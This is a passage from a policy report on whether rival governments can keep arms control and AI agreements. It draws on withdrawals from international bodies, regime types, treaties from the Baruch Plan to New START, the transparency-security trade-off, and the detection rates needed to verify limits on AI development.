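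The American record with UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, fits this account better than one based on populism. The United States left under Ronald Reagan, who was not a populist in this report's sense, after his government announced the departure in 1983. It returned under George W. Bush in 2003, left again under Trump in 2018 and returned under Joe Biden in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

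The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi contradicted this finding in 2022, concluding that nationalism does drive withdrawals, which suggests that the answer depends partly on how researchers measure nationalism. The data also cover only formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they exclude Trump's decision to abandon the Iran nuclear deal. A government can also obstruct an organisation without leaving it. The United States has delayed its dues to the United Nations and blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

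In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, a list that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. Only a handful of the 66 are among the roughly 90 formal organisations the United States belongs to, and the list leaves out the most powerful ones, such as the World Bank. The government appears to be staying where it has influence rather than rejecting all cooperation. That could still be a problem for AI safety, because a new international body would offer little influence at first.

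Some leaders leave an agreement because it threatens them personally. Rodrigo Duterte, the populist president of the Philippines, announced in March 2018 that his country would quit the International Criminal Court, weeks after its prosecutor had begun examining killings in his war on drugs. The court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member. In March 2025, under his successor, police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague.

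### When elections undo promises

Accountability to voters may make democracies less reliable. Voters change their minds and replace their leaders, and a new leader may have won by attacking agreements the old one signed. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, point out that an alliance can last a long time without its members being willing to fight for one another, and argue that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war.

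*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, accepts that democracies honour their alliances at higher rates but questions whether democracy is the reason. For example, many democracies have peaceful neighbours and settled borders, so their allies may ask less of them. Their allies also do not fully trust them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Biden promised to defend "every inch" of NATO territory, but Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons.

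The Iran nuclear deal is the clearest recent case of a country abandoning an international commitment after an election. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and allow more inspections in return for sanctions relief. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal, so Barack Obama made it as a political commitment rather than a treaty. Forty-seven Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump campaigned against the deal, and on 8 May 2018 he abandoned it and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year after the US withdrawal.

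Trump had reasons for leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Some of its limits would expire, it did not cover Iran's missiles, and Iran had hidden nuclear facilities from inspectors in earlier years. But authoritarian Iran was observing the main limits when the democratic United States withdrew. Audience costs did not restrain Trump because he had promised his supporters that he would leave the deal Obama had made.

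Such reversals are less dangerous when they are public, because other governments can respond. Trump announced his decision on television, so Iran could respond to it. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned it, and other governments could not respond to a breach they had not confirmed. Secret cheating is harder in a country with a free press and an independent legislature, although free elections make public reversals more likely.

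### What an autocrat can deliver

An autocrat can sometimes carry out an unpopular agreement that an elected legislature would reject. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto climate protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. The year before, senators had voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries. Muammar Gaddafi needed no elected legislature's approval when he decided in December 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear programme. Within weeks, American aircraft flew some of the equipment out of the country.

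In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes. North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm. Way and Weeks warn that removing personalist rulers by force makes those who remain more determined to get nuclear weapons. A personalist ruler can disarm his country quickly, but he also has the most reason to fear what will happen to him afterwards. Democracies would need to convince him that they would keep their commitments even after a change of government.

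Even a secure autocrat may not honour a promise. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. FireEye, an American security firm, reported the following June that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military was one possible cause. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency accused China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. Xi had been in power throughout, so a change of Chinese leader cannot explain any breach, though relations between the two countries had become much worse by then.

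### Easy promises

The fall in Chinese hacking illustrates a general problem with judging agreements by compliance. States choose which agreements to join, and they prefer those that require little. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high rates of compliance may show only that most agreements require governments to do what they would have done anyway. For example, a government that signs ten agreements requiring no change and keeps them all has a better compliance record than one that keeps eight of ten demanding agreements, even though only the second government has changed its behaviour.

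Regimes may choose different kinds of agreement, which affects comparisons of how well they comply. Autocracies are quick to sign treaties that protect foreign investors, and investors rarely sue some of them. By 2013 investors had brought 19 cases against Mexico and 15 against Canada, but none against Belarus. Belarus may have treated investors well, or it may have had too few of them for many disputes to arise. *Enlightened Dictators?* (Hafner-Burton, Pevehouse and Schneider, 2023) finds that many organisations run by authoritarian governments formally commit themselves to good governance, although those governments do not practise it at home. Members risk little by making a promise that they all have the same reason not to enforce.

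An agreement can also help a ruler against his opponents. *The Politics of Punishment* (2024) finds that dictators are most likely to join the International Criminal Court when they face strong political opponents, because its prosecutors may pursue those opponents. Dictators who join are then less likely to commit violence and more likely to stay in power, but this is not because the treaty restrains them. Duterte made the same calculation when he withdrew the Philippines from the court, which had become a danger to him.

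Secrecy also biases the evidence, because researchers can count only known breaches and closed governments are better at hiding theirs. An authoritarian state's clean record is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than a democracy's. A country's type of regime can also change, sometimes under the same leader, so its past record may not predict how it will behave.

### Which findings could apply to AI?

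The distinction between personalist and other authoritarian rule probably applies to AI. A personalist ruler could have an even stronger motive for wanting AI than for wanting the bomb, because AI might replace the soldiers he fears as well as deter foreigners. He would then have a strong reason to cheat on limits to military AI. The implications for China are less clear. Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and many scholars think he has moved the country back towards personalist rule. If they are right, the better record of single-party regimes offers limited reassurance, especially as the recent understandings between the United States and China depend heavily on two leaders.

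The finding about who starts nuclear programmes is less useful for AI. Very few countries ever tried to build nuclear weapons, which have no commercial use, whereas companies in both democracies and autocracies already build frontier AI for profit. The question for AI is who would stop or slow down, and the nuclear data contain few examples of countries doing either.

Audience costs may be weak in both countries. Voters cannot see a forbidden training run inside a data centre, and they might approve of it if they believe the winner of the race will dominate the world. Chinese party leaders might react the same way. A leader who broke the agreement would then face almost no penalty at home, or even gain support, so compliance would depend on the chance of exposure and the penalty from abroad.

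The reassuring figures on withdrawal are also a poor guide to an agreement limiting AI. A country that leaves UNESCO can return years later and resume its work there, but a country that leaves an AI agreement could keep whatever it develops while outside it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one country's exit rarely causes others, except when the country is powerful. Both essential members of an AI agreement would be powerful, and if one left, the other would probably stop observing the limits.

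Notice periods might help. Most international organisations require members to give six months to a year's notice before withdrawing. A year is longer than the estimated gap between the leading American models and the best open Chinese ones. If a departing government kept to the limits during that time, the others could prepare or try to persuade it to stay. This would help with a public reversal like the one over Iran, but not with a government that stayed in the agreement and cheated.

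The selection problem fully applies here. China and the United States have affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both may well honour this because neither seems to want to hand that decision to AI. Even from perfect compliance, each government would learn very little about whether the other would accept a limit that required a sacrifice. A better early test would be a promise that requires both sides to give something up and that each can check, such as reporting serious incidents at their own companies even when the reports are embarrassing.

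## How have rival governments limited nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

Governments that expected each other to cheat have still agreed to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some of these agreements have lasted for decades. The agreements worked best when each side could check the other's compliance, for example by photographing missile silos from space. The least successful were those on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing in secret after promising to give them up. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this pattern by a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military secrets.

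The table compares the main cases, including one that never took effect.

| Agreement | Main rivals | What it limited | Checks | Cheating | What sustained or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, Soviet Union | All atomic weapons and materials | International authority with inspectors | None, as it never took effect | Each side wanted the other to go first |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union | Nuclear tests, except underground | Each side's own instruments | Radioactive leaks from underground tests | In force; both could keep testing underground |
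| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Many pairs of neighbours | Spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | Iraq, Libya, North Korea | In force; members gain from their neighbours' restraint |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | A Soviet radar in Siberia | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Land-based missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | Inspectors and satellites | Russia, according to NATO | The United States left in 2019 |
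| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Inspectors, data exchange, satellites | Russia halted inspections and data exchange in 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | All biological weapons | None | Soviet Union, on a huge scale | In force, still without inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | United States, Russia, many others | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Syria; Russia, according to Britain | In force; declared stockpiles are gone |

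### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed the most ambitious scheme less than a year after it destroyed Hiroshima. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, proposed that an international authority control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Any country that began such work on its own would then reveal its intentions. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first bombs, notes that the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

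President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban and destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, and then discuss how to check compliance.

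Under the American plan, Stalin would have had to stop his bomb project and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. The Soviet plan would have required Truman to disarm without being able to inspect the Soviet Union, and he told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In July 1946, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

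Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. If they are right, Baruch's demand about the veto, which critics often blame, probably did not decide the outcome. They also warn against relying too much on one case, especially since historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. But the episode shows that a government with a monopoly on a weapon can seriously consider giving it up, even if its support for the idea is shallow.

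### The partial test ban

Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections for five years. Instruments could detect tests in the air from far away but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet officials regarded compulsory visits as a cover for espionage. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

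The two sides then agreed to leave out the tests they could not easily check. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspectors. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. Some Soviet and American tests leaked radioactivity across borders, which technically broke the treaty, but neither government thought the leaks were reason enough to end the treaty. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the air, China until 1980.

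The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably helped persuade Khrushchev to accept a partial ban on nuclear tests. He had rejected much the same offer from the Americans and British in August 1962, but accepted it eleven months later. In between, he and President John F. Kennedy had come close to nuclear war, and they had set up a hotline between their capitals in June 1963. But Khrushchev also had other reasons to accept. He had finished a large series of tests by then, and his quarrel with China had become so bitter that he had less to lose by dealing with Washington.

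### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting it.

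India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq joined, but hid a weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited some of its other nuclear sites. The inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly been checking sites that governments declared, so in 1997 it introduced a voluntary extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

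North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it admitted. Other governments found no penalty that would make it stop, and it announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. South Africa, by contrast, built six bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. Most members have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, partly because each is safer if its neighbours do the same, and partly because many never wanted them.

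### Missile limits from SALT to New START

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of both superpowers' long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections inside each country. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not really want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either, and the proposal failed. Eight years later Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a fairly similar agreement, SALT I, without inspectors. It relied on satellite photography, which had become good enough for each side to count the other's launchers. Satellites could photograph silos but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

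Satellites may not be the whole explanation. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had largely caught up. The agreement also did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Both sides fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their totals of long-range warheads rose steeply during the 1970s.

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses the treaty to show that governments can negotiate to reduce weapons, make war less likely and gain an advantage, all at the same time. Two sides can therefore sign the same treaty for different purposes. In 1983 American analysts used satellites to spot a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989,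 when they admitted it and agreed to take the radar down.

The next big step was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The missiles it covered travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone were not enough to check compliance. For the first time, the Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of its missile sites. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. In 1991 the START I treaty began large cuts in long-range weapons. The world's nuclear warheads fell from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 by 2025, though some of this reduction would probably have happened without treaties because the Cold War ended.

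New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last of the series. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that it limited each side to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to American inspections while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the limits anyway. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also halted the exchange of data.

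### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. According to Fox News, he called New START a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating, and his officials objected that it covered neither China nor Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have around 4,000 each. Russia says any wider treaty should also include Britain and France.

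The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both sides wanted new talks soon, but its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, ruled out an informal extension of the limits (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The two countries' armed forces agreed to reopen a high-level line of communication that had been closed since 2021. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). By late September, Peskov was complaining that such complicated negotiations should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

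On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and no country should start one, repeating a 1985 declaration by Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. It may still lead to an arms control agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty two years after the 1985 declaration. But Reagan and Gorbachev already had negotiators working on missile limits when they met.

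### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers thought them unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons.

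Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, to hide a much larger weapons programme. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American programme had in fact ended, but the treaty gave Soviet officials no way to check.

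In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, later admitted that the military was responsible. Then in 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues confirmed the leak by showing that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

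Even this did not lead governments to add inspections. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, historians of the Soviet programme whom Coe and Vaynman cite, say that in 1991 the United States opposed stronger checks mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological attack. It opposed them again in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection agreement. Inspectors would have had to visit laboratories where the same microbes and equipment can serve medicine, defence or attack, and the companies and armies that owned these laboratories did not want to let outsiders in.

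### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and can visit both military sites and ordinary chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, mostly because of cost and local fears of pollution. Few governments saw the delay as cheating, since inspectors could watch the stocks shrink.

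American officials disagreed in 1984 about how much access to give inspectors, according to Coe and Vaynman. The Defense Department's civilian leaders wanted them to have "unimpeded" access to every military or government site. The State Department, the intelligence agencies and the military chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could then enter any secret American facility just by making a complaint. The final treaty lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but the inspected country can shield unrelated secrets. No member has ever made such a demand.

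Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Yet international investigators later found that Bashar al-Assad's forces had attacked people with chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and with sarin in April 2017. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that members of the convention may own but not use as a weapon. The 2017 sarin attack suggested that Assad had hidden part of his stock or made more.

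Assad continued to use chemical weapons after investigators detected his attacks. In November 2017 his ally Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, and the OPCW did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The agreement still removed a large stockpile that Assad, or rebels who captured it, could have used. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent, six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock. Russia denied the accusation.

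### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating cannot fully explain why governments refuse arms control, because a government can always remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors. Inspectors are also cheap compared with an arms race or a war, so a full explanation has to account for why governments so often keep them out.

Their model has two states. B might secretly build a new weapon, and A can respond by attacking or building weapons of its own. Each period, a secret attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, A discovers it with probability τ. A deal creates a joint benefit S, because neither side has to pay for an arms race or a war, and A can use this benefit to reward B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it, and δ, which is below 1, reduces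 the value of whatever comes a period later. B can resist cheating if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, either because its attempt succeeds and becomes known or because A discovers it first. The right side is what B can expect to gain. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 0.5, A needs a 31% chance of discovering an attempt in each period if G is 3, 53% if G is 4, and 75% if G is 5. A total ban on a decisive weapon therefore needs closer checking than a cap of a hundred weapons, because the first few weapons change the balance of power more than a few beyond the cap would.

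If satellites and spies give A a high enough chance of catching B cheating, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, B has to open itself to inspection, which may show A where B is weak and make attacking B more attractive than keeping the deal. A deal is then possible only if A needs no more openness than B can safely allow. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

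The theory fits the talks between the two world wars quite well. The great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but could not agree on aircraft or armies, because a factory that makes airliners can soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told which a factory was making, but Britain refused them, partly because its own military stores were so low that its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

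The model fits the Biological Weapons Convention less well. It predicts no deal, because outsiders had little chance of spotting a secret laboratory, yet more than a hundred governments eventually signed one, possibly because American officials cared little about the weapon and so did not insist on checks. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the treaty, as the model would predict for a state that was tempted to cheat and that nobody could monitor.

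### Inspectors at a Soviet missile factory

The INF negotiations are the theory's best case because the two sides first failed and then succeeded. In the early 1980s the Americans demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. Soviet officials thought inspectors would use this right to study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States and might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

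One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage inside its container while revealing little else. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations. But both governments accepted the scanner because it was likely enough to catch a serious violation and put few enough secrets at risk.

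Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, warned that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the forces' weakness and disorganisation. The politicians overruled him. They had decided that inspections would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. Inspections could even give Gorbachev more control over the military and its industries. The Soviet army's secrets were much the same as under Gorbachev's predecessors, so how severe the trade-off is depends partly on who is judging it.

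### Inspectors at Saddam's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but their inspections could also expose the secrets that kept Saddam Hussein alive. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, point out that the Special Security Office, responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam. His palaces were big enough to conceal a laboratory, but inspectors who searched them would learn how his bodyguards worked. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams.

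Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Almost every site where it obstructed inspectors was connected with Saddam's security, but American officials saw the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were still running. They had almost no direct evidence, and took the lack of it as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. The United States invaded the following year.

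Koblentz found no evidence for the view, once held by many analysts, that Saddam resisted inspection because he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. He found a lot of evidence against it, including recordings of Saddam's meetings in which officials discussed the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off, inspections would have satisfied the United States and prevented the war. This is doubtful, because overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and proof that he had disarmed might not have saved him.

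Gorbachev and Saddam both ran closed states, but inspection strengthened Gorbachev against his rivals at home, while it could have helped Saddam's rivals kill him. A ruler's view of inspection thus depends partly on what inspectors might see besides weapons.

### When nobody punishes cheating

Assad's chemical attacks show that discovering a violation does not always lead to a response, although it does in Coe and Vaynman's model. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it took another five years to leave the treaty.

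The institute quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who claimed in 1992 that arms control works only between countries friendly enough not to need it. The INF Treaty is a strong counterexample, at least for the years when both sides complied with it. Reagan signed it less than five years after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". A slow response to a violation does not necessarily show weakness. Publishing the evidence may reveal how a government obtained it, making the next violation harder to detect, and may persuade other members that the agreement is not worth keeping.

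### What moved the leaders?

Crises alone did not produce agreements. Hiroshima was a bigger shock than any later crisis, but it mainly led Stalin to speed up his own bomb project. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev ended an almost three-year pause in nuclear testing. In late 1983, when tension was as high as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. The Cuban crisis may have had a different effect because both leaders had made mistakes, had seen how little they controlled events, and already had a draft treaty to return to.

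Cost is also a weak explanation for why Gorbachev accepted inspections. Soviet military spending was already a heavy burden in the 1970s, when the CIA put it at 11 to 13% of national income, but Brezhnev never let inspectors into his missile factories. Cost gave Gorbachev a reason to want an agreement, but it didn't determine whether he would accept the terms.

Reagan and Gorbachev both seem to have had a horror of nuclear war. Reagan wrote in his diary in 1983 that a television film about a nuclear attack had left him "greatly depressed". This horror led them to negotiate, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence system, which he believed in and would not give up. They reached a deal on intermediate-range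 missiles only after Gorbachev stopped insisting, in February 1987, that it depend on missile defence.

A change of leader may matter even before anyone knows what the new leader believes. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a dissertation on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007, Vaynman (2014) finds that leadership changes and public unrest both made such agreements more likely. In a later book of the same title, Vaynman argues that these events make rivals less sure of each other. A government that is certain its rival will cheat does not negotiate, but if it becomes unsure, it may find an agreement worth trying as long as there are strong inspections.

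In an example with invented numbers, a government gains 4 from an honest partner and loses 6 from a cheating one. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 2 but subtract 0.5 from the government's payoff.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −5.0 | −1.9 |

If a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival doesn't mean to cooperate, no agreement is worth having. If it thinks the chance is 50%, an agreement is worth having, but only with inspectors. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 may have moved American officials from the first view to the second. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were also watching Washington, where the Iran-Contra scandal and lost elections had weakened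 Reagan.

If Vaynman is right, leaders do not need to trust each other before they negotiate, but opportunities to negotiate are hard to plan. Stalin and Truman stayed in power throughout the dispute over the Baruch Plan, and each became more certain of the other's intentions as it went on.

### How often do rivals agree?

The famous treaties make arms control look easier than it is, because people forget the proposals that failed. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is less than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Even that count overstates how often rivals agree, because it includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between countries with fairly good relations.

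Vaynman's total also doesn't show how often rivals reach agreement, because it doesn't include how many rivalries could have produced one, including those in which nobody proposed anything. Coe and Vaynman give some idea of the scale of failure. They study three arms races, which involved Iraq, the great powers between the wars and the Cold War superpowers, and find that the trade-off blocked important deals in each. Together, these races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries.

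Hostility may not explain why there are so few arms control agreements, at least among the strongest states. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises a study by Tobias Risse, who finds that a rivalry with another major power makes little difference to a major power's support for arms control. Such a rivalry increases both the benefits of limiting the rival and the drawbacks of accepting limits. Smaller states with a major power as a rival become less supportive, because the major powers can shape the terms in their own favour. However, Risse measures what governments say they support, and stating support is easier than signing an agreement.

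Several of the failures later turned into agreements. The superpowers spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests, then agreed to ban most kinds. SALT I revived the idea behind the 1964 freeze eight years later, and the INF Treaty followed four years after the Soviet walkout. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph it from the air, which the Soviet Union dismissed as spying. Russia, the United States and more than twenty other countries signed a treaty allowing such flights in 1992. Trump took the United States out of it in 2020, and Russia left the year after.

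## Can governments check one another's AI development without trust?

Governments can currently check one another's AI development only in part. Inspectors could already count the chips in known data centres and interview staff, if governments let them in. They could not yet reliably check what the chips were doing without exposing secrets, and nobody has a dependable way to find chips that a government has hidden. Researchers made quick progress in 2026, but most of the new methods are still designs or simulations, or have been tested on only one chip.

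### How likely does detection have to be?

Checks do not have to catch every violation, as long as they make cheating a bad bet. The earlier game between two governments gives a rough idea of how good they would need to be. As before, e is a government's fear of its rival's win, and p is the chance that a government that rushes and wins causes a disaster. Suppose both have agreed to be careful and one secretly rushes. The other discovers this with probability q, and then rushes too. The cheat can expect:

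q(1 − p)(1 − e/2) + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − qe/2)

Staying careful pays 1 − e/2, so neither government gains by cheating if:

q ≥ (e − 2p) / (e(1 − p))

The table shows the lowest chance of detection that keeps both careful.

| Fear of the rival's win | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| e = 0.8 | 83% | 62.5% | 36% |
| e = 1 | 89% | 75% | 57% |

Governments can therefore rely on much weaker checks if they are less frightened or if they take the risk of an accident seriously. If both governments thought rushing was perfectly safe, detection would have to be certain.

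The formula assumes that a government that rushes alone always wins, that there are no false alarms, and that the only penalty for cheating is the other side's decision to rush. Sanctions would lower the required detection rates. The formula also assumes that the other government finds out early enough to catch up. If it finds out late and has only a 25% chance of winning, then with p = 0.2 and e = 0.8, cheating would have an expected payoff of 0.64 even if detection were certain, compared with 0.60 for care. False alarms matter less in this game. A 10% chance that a false alarm makes both governments rush raises the required detection rate from 62.5% to about 66%.

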